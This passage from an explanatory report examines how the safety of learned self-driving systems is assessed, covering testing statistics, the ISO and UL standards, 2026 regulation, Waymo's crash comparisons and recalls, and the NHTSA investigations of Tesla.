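One claim might be that the car avoids a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead on the street with the parked van. The developer of a modular system can split this into claims about the detector, the planner and the brakes, and test each one separately.

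Splitting the system into parts that can be tested separately greatly reduces the testing needed. A run of $n$ tests without a failure supports a failure rate of at most about $3/n$, as explained below. Showing that a camera detector and a separate lidar check each miss fewer than one pedestrian in 100 therefore takes about 300 failure-free tests of each. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian less than once in 10,000 cases. Showing the same for a system that can be tested only as a whole takes about 30,000 failure-free tests.

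A joint network is hard to split up in this way. UniTeD's object boxes depend partly on its plan, so a miss rate measured while the car follows its lane may not hold when it pulls out. After a crash, engineers also have no separate component that they can find at fault and repair.

Engineers usually verify software by comparing its behaviour with written requirements, but the requirements for a self-driving car cannot be written out in full. Engineers can require the car to yield to pedestrians, but they cannot list every pattern of pixels that indicates a half-hidden person. In a learned system, much of the specification is implicit in the training data, including the recorded drivers' mistakes.

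Retraining can also change any behaviour, because it adjusts weights that all the tasks share. When Kim and colleagues pruned Alpamayo 1.5, one version crossed on amber where the original had stopped, even though its AlpaSim score had risen. Evidence about an old version therefore supports a new one only if the developer can argue that the relevant behaviour has stayed the same.

A Waymo recall shows how changing one part of a driving system can expose a fault in another. Waymo's cars had a feature that made them move off when they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. It caused no known trouble around school buses until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. According to the US road safety regulator's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), the software in cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes classified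 them as blocking it, and they drove on while its red lights were flashing. Police issued 12 citations before the fix reached all 3,067 vehicles. Waymo doesn't say whether the changed predictor was a foundation model, but any planner that relies on learned predictions could have the same kind of fault.

### Four standards

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how easily a driver could keep control. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. For random hardware failures, the targets are fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours at levels B and C, and fewer than one per 100 million hours at level D. These match the rates that Topan and colleagues give for driving as a whole. The standard has no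 such numbers for software and instead sets requirements for how it is developed.

A planner can overlook a half-hidden pedestrian even when every chip and every line of code works as designed. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers have to test the known situations in which a correctly working system is dangerous, and search for unknown ones. For a learned planner, this search is the hardest part, because nobody has listed most of the rare situations in the long tail.

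ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both approaches to AI in road vehicles and adds requirements for training data, evidence about the trained model, and monitoring in use. UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, lists what a safety case must cover for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test, so meeting it shows that a car's safety case is complete but does not establish the car's level of risk.

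### What regulators require in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for driverless systems, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The framework is based on a safety case and a safety management system, which is a company's procedures for finding and handling risks, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that testing can combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and that monitoring continues after release.

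The new regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. It is part of a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United States and China are outside that agreement, and a parallel UN text serves countries like them. The international motoring federation (FIA), in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

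The EU introduced approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, at first with a limit of 1,500 vehicles a year for each type. China has issued individual permits. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two cars that can drive themselves in set conditions with a driver ready to take over, each only on named roads and up to a set speed.

The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates and oversees recalls. States decide who may run driverless cars. In April 2026, California approved rules that require safety cases (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). A developer must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy. The minimum is 50,000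 miles per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

### How many miles a fatality claim needs

Suppose a system causes deaths at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the system is no worse than human drivers, a developer needs enough miles that a system exactly as deadly as humans would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

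$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022 and a range of 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At the 2022 rate, the developer needs about 224 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph about ten years. One death raises the requirement to 354 million miles, and two raise it to 470 million. Without a death, the requirement is 214 million miles at a rate of 1.4 and 272 million at 1.1.

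Hyper Diffusion Planner's road test covered 200 km, or 124 miles. An average human driver would cause a death in about one in 600,000 drives of that length, and a system 1,000 times as deadly would still complete the test without a death 99.8% of the time. California's 50,000 miles of testing are also too few, because the same system would have about an even chance of completing them without a death. Short tests can reveal gross faults, such as a planner that needs constant takeovers, but they provide almost no evidence about the death rate.

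Testing safety on more common events takes far fewer miles. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and the last column shows how long it would take to drive the required miles at that pace. The two injury rates are Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers in its cities.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
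| Death | 0.0134 | 224 million | 13 months |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 weeks |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1 to 2 days |

Strictly, the whole count must come from one unchanged system. The release that led to the school-bus recall was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began replacing it, so even Waymo cannot collect a fatality record for each version. It could check each version against serious injuries if almost the whole fleet ran it for a month. A company with a few dozen cars can do neither, so its safety case has to rely on tests and simulation.

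The arithmetic also requires matching units. The US death rate counts people killed, but a fleet operator counts its own vehicles in crashes. Because crashes often involve two vehicles, the human rate per vehicle is higher than the rate per crash. For 2022, Waymo gives a human rate of 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, but 1.9 crashes. An operator that compared its own crashed vehicles per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

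### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts its crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. It compares them with a human benchmark based on police records and mileage from the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

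On this basis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Allowing for chance in so small a number, the reduction in these crashes is still at least about 85%.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split it by crash type. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crashes between vehicles at intersections fell most.

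The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, ran its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers. Its researchers took federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places.

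| Place | Injury crashes, Waymo's comparison | Crashes people would report, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |
| All areas | −82% | −68% |

The two columns cover different crashes and periods, and the Austin sample in the IIHS study is small. The largest disagreement that small numbers do not obviously explain is in San Francisco. Part of it may come from Waymo's weighting, which raises the human benchmark if Waymo's cars spend most of their time on the busiest streets. Across all cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

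Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, but Waymo's reduction relative to that rate falls only from 82% to 74%.

Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, accounted for the age of the cars. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those of model years 2018 to 2021. The comparison with human drivers also does not adjust for time of day, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance.

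Rear-end crashes fell least among the main types, by 48% compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. They account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these figures don't show whether other drivers were careless or the cars braked unexpectedly.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Instead, it simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence of what the system can do in known kinds of crash, but reconstructions of crashes between human drivers cannot include mistakes that only software makes.

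### Recalls and the closed freeways

Waymo's crash record covers surface streets only, whereas three of its five recalls since December 2025 involve conditions that the record hardly tests. NHTSA's recall reports and the press coverage give these details:

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drives on past stopped school buses | Software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slows but does not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Restrictions by place and weather, final fix in development |
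| July 2026 | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones at speed | Software and operational changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving stopped, no final fix yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Fails to stay stopped for officers directing traffic | Software |

In the flood case, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that an empty car detected the water on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The failure was therefore in the car's decision to continue rather than in its perception.

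Waymo took longer to deal with the construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It took its cars off freeways again on 19 May, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

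The update did not prevent eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, a car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo released another update that day, but three days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides in every city. Before the cars can return, the state requires proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

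*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. The low crash rate on surface streets can therefore be correct even though the freeway behaviour is unacceptable. It is useful to count dangerous behaviour as well as crashes, because thirteen events in two months were enough to reveal a fault that a crash statistic would have missed.

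They also weaken the claim, which every safety case depends on, that the developer can tell when a fix has worked. Waymo released the school-bus update after what it called successful validation. In November 2026 NHTSA asked whether the update had failed, because most of the violations in its inquiry happened after the release, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

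### Investigations of Tesla

Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving software as driver assistance, so a person must watch the road and take over when needed. NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which can arise even when nothing is broken, as when a camera faces low sun. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, into about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights and driven against the direction of traffic.

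Most federal crash reports on driver assistance involve Tesla, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this to the size of Tesla's fleet rather than a higher risk per mile. A fair comparison would need the number of miles driven with the system on, broken down by road type. It would also have to separate the software's driving from the human's, because a crash that an attentive driver prevents never appears in the data. Waymo's record and Tesla's reports therefore cannot show whose planner is better.

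Mileage data is also missing for other robotaxi operators. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counts 927 crashes that automated-vehicle companies reported to NHTSA in 12 months. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the one company that publishes its driverless miles.

### Which models are on the road

Waymo's driving system is built on a foundation model, but its safety record also depends on lidar and radar, detailed maps, a separate check on every trajectory, remote staff who advise the car, and the choice of where and when to drive. No published comparison isolates the effect of any one factor, so the 82% reduction is evidence for the whole service and cannot be credited to the foundation model.

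Nobody can calculate a crash rate for diffusion planners as a group, because public crash statistics don't include the type of planner in each car. Tesla switched to a single network in 2024, but we can't tell from that how the network generates a trajectory. Xiaomi has published the most detail about a diffusion planner in a real car, but the least evidence from the road. NVIDIA has published Alpamayo's design and has an end-to-end network on the road in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

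Companies plan to put more such models on the road. Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, has chosen Alpamayo for planned robotaxis built by the US carmaker Lucid. Waymo and Toyota plan a driverless fleet of Toyota's electric bZ4X for 2027.

The published Alpamayo scores are only a starting point for Bolt, because the cars will presumably use a compact model distilled from one of the large ones. The safety case has to cover that compact model, with Lucid's sensors and brakes, on the streets where Bolt intends to operate. It also has to address how much of the evidence will still apply when NVIDIA releases the next version.
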